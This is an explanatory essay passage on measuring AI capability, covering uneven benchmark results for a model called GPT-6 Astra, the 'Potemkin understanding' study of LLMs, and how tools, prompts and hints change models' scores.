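The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra vary widely between tests. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics. In October, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that it had solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each requiring a calculation that might take a world expert up to a day. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. But Astra scored only about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

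A gap between a model's scores on two tests may only mean that one test is harder. But if difficulty means how many people would fail, Astra did better on the harder test, scoring 97.6 on Tier 4 and 21 on the index. Very few people could solve a Tier 4 problem, whereas a freelancer had completed each project in the index. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern strange intelligence.

But the Remote Labor Index is also a demanding standard of generality, because the model has to match a different specialist on each project, in fields that include architecture, animation and game development. A good architect who attempted all the projects would probably fail most of them. So 21 per cent is low compared with a team of professionals, but it may be quite high compared with any single person.

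Such gaps can also close quickly. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, reported a best score of 2.5 per cent on the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and models have since improved greatly on that test too, sooner than they did on the index. What a model can't do is therefore weak evidence about what its successors won't be able to do, even if each new model's abilities are as uneven as the last one's.

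### Passing a test made for people

Examiners can test a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, and examiners know which questions reveal those misunderstandings. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues argued in 2025 that the same questions may not work for a model. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may correctly answer every question that would reveal a person's misunderstanding and still be unable to use the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

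In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, but recognised the mistake when asked. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake would not normally have made it.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly, and measured failure on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The average failure score was 0.55 for recognising examples of a concept, and 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them.

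A correct definition is not very strong evidence of understanding in people either. The schoolchildren in Delhi could do written division but had trouble with the same arithmetic in a market. The experiment shows that these models sometimes defined a concept correctly but failed to use it, but it does not show that people do this less often. The general argument about exams does not depend on how often models or people fail in this way.

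The seven models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Astra's 49 correct physics calculations are hard to explain as recited definitions, because the problems were unpublished and required the model to use what it knew. The calculations are good evidence about physics but weaker evidence about poetry, since the argument is that one can't assume a model's successes are connected in the way a person's would be.

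### The same model with different tools and prompts

Most comparisons between models change the model and try to hold everything else constant. The leaderboard that Zhu analysed, for example, runs every model with the same testing software. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how much the software contributes, which requires keeping the model the same and changing its context.

In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (April 2025), OpenAI reported testing both models on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, with and without the ability to run Python programs. It also tested o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, with and without Python and a web browser.

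| Model and test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini on the AIME | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| o3 on the AIME | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o3 on Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3% | 24.9% |

Access to Python cut o4-mini's error rate on the AIME from 7.3 to 0.5 per cent, with no change to the model. o4-mini beats o3 when both models have Python and when neither does. But o3 with Python beats o4-mini without it, so a comparison that didn't mention the tools could put either model first.

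A prompt can improve a model's performance as much as a tool can. In March 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer service for an airline. By itself, the model completed about a third of the tasks. With a tool for writing down its thoughts between steps, it completed about 40 per cent. Adding instructions with examples of how to reason about the airline's rules raised this to well over half. The examples contained knowledge of the task, so part of the success came from the person at Anthropic who wrote them.

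These experiments confirm that a model's benchmark score depends on its context, including its tools and instructions, so a score quoted without them is incomplete. As with Otto and his street grid, this doesn't settle whether intelligence also depends on context. A tool can help some models more than others, so even a ranking of models can depend on which tools they have. On the AIME, one tool raised o3's score by 9.5 points and o4-mini's by 6.8, partly because o4-mini had less room to improve.

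Hernández-Orallo's test shows an even larger effect of context. With the right hint, Qwen3-14B could continue every series that passed his checks, including series that GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, would probably fail without a hint. The comparison favors Qwen3-14B, because a hint may state the whole rule and the checks removed any series for which no hint worked. But it resembles the situation on King William Island. The hard part was finding the rule, and an agent that gets the rule from someone else can succeed where a more capable agent working alone fails.
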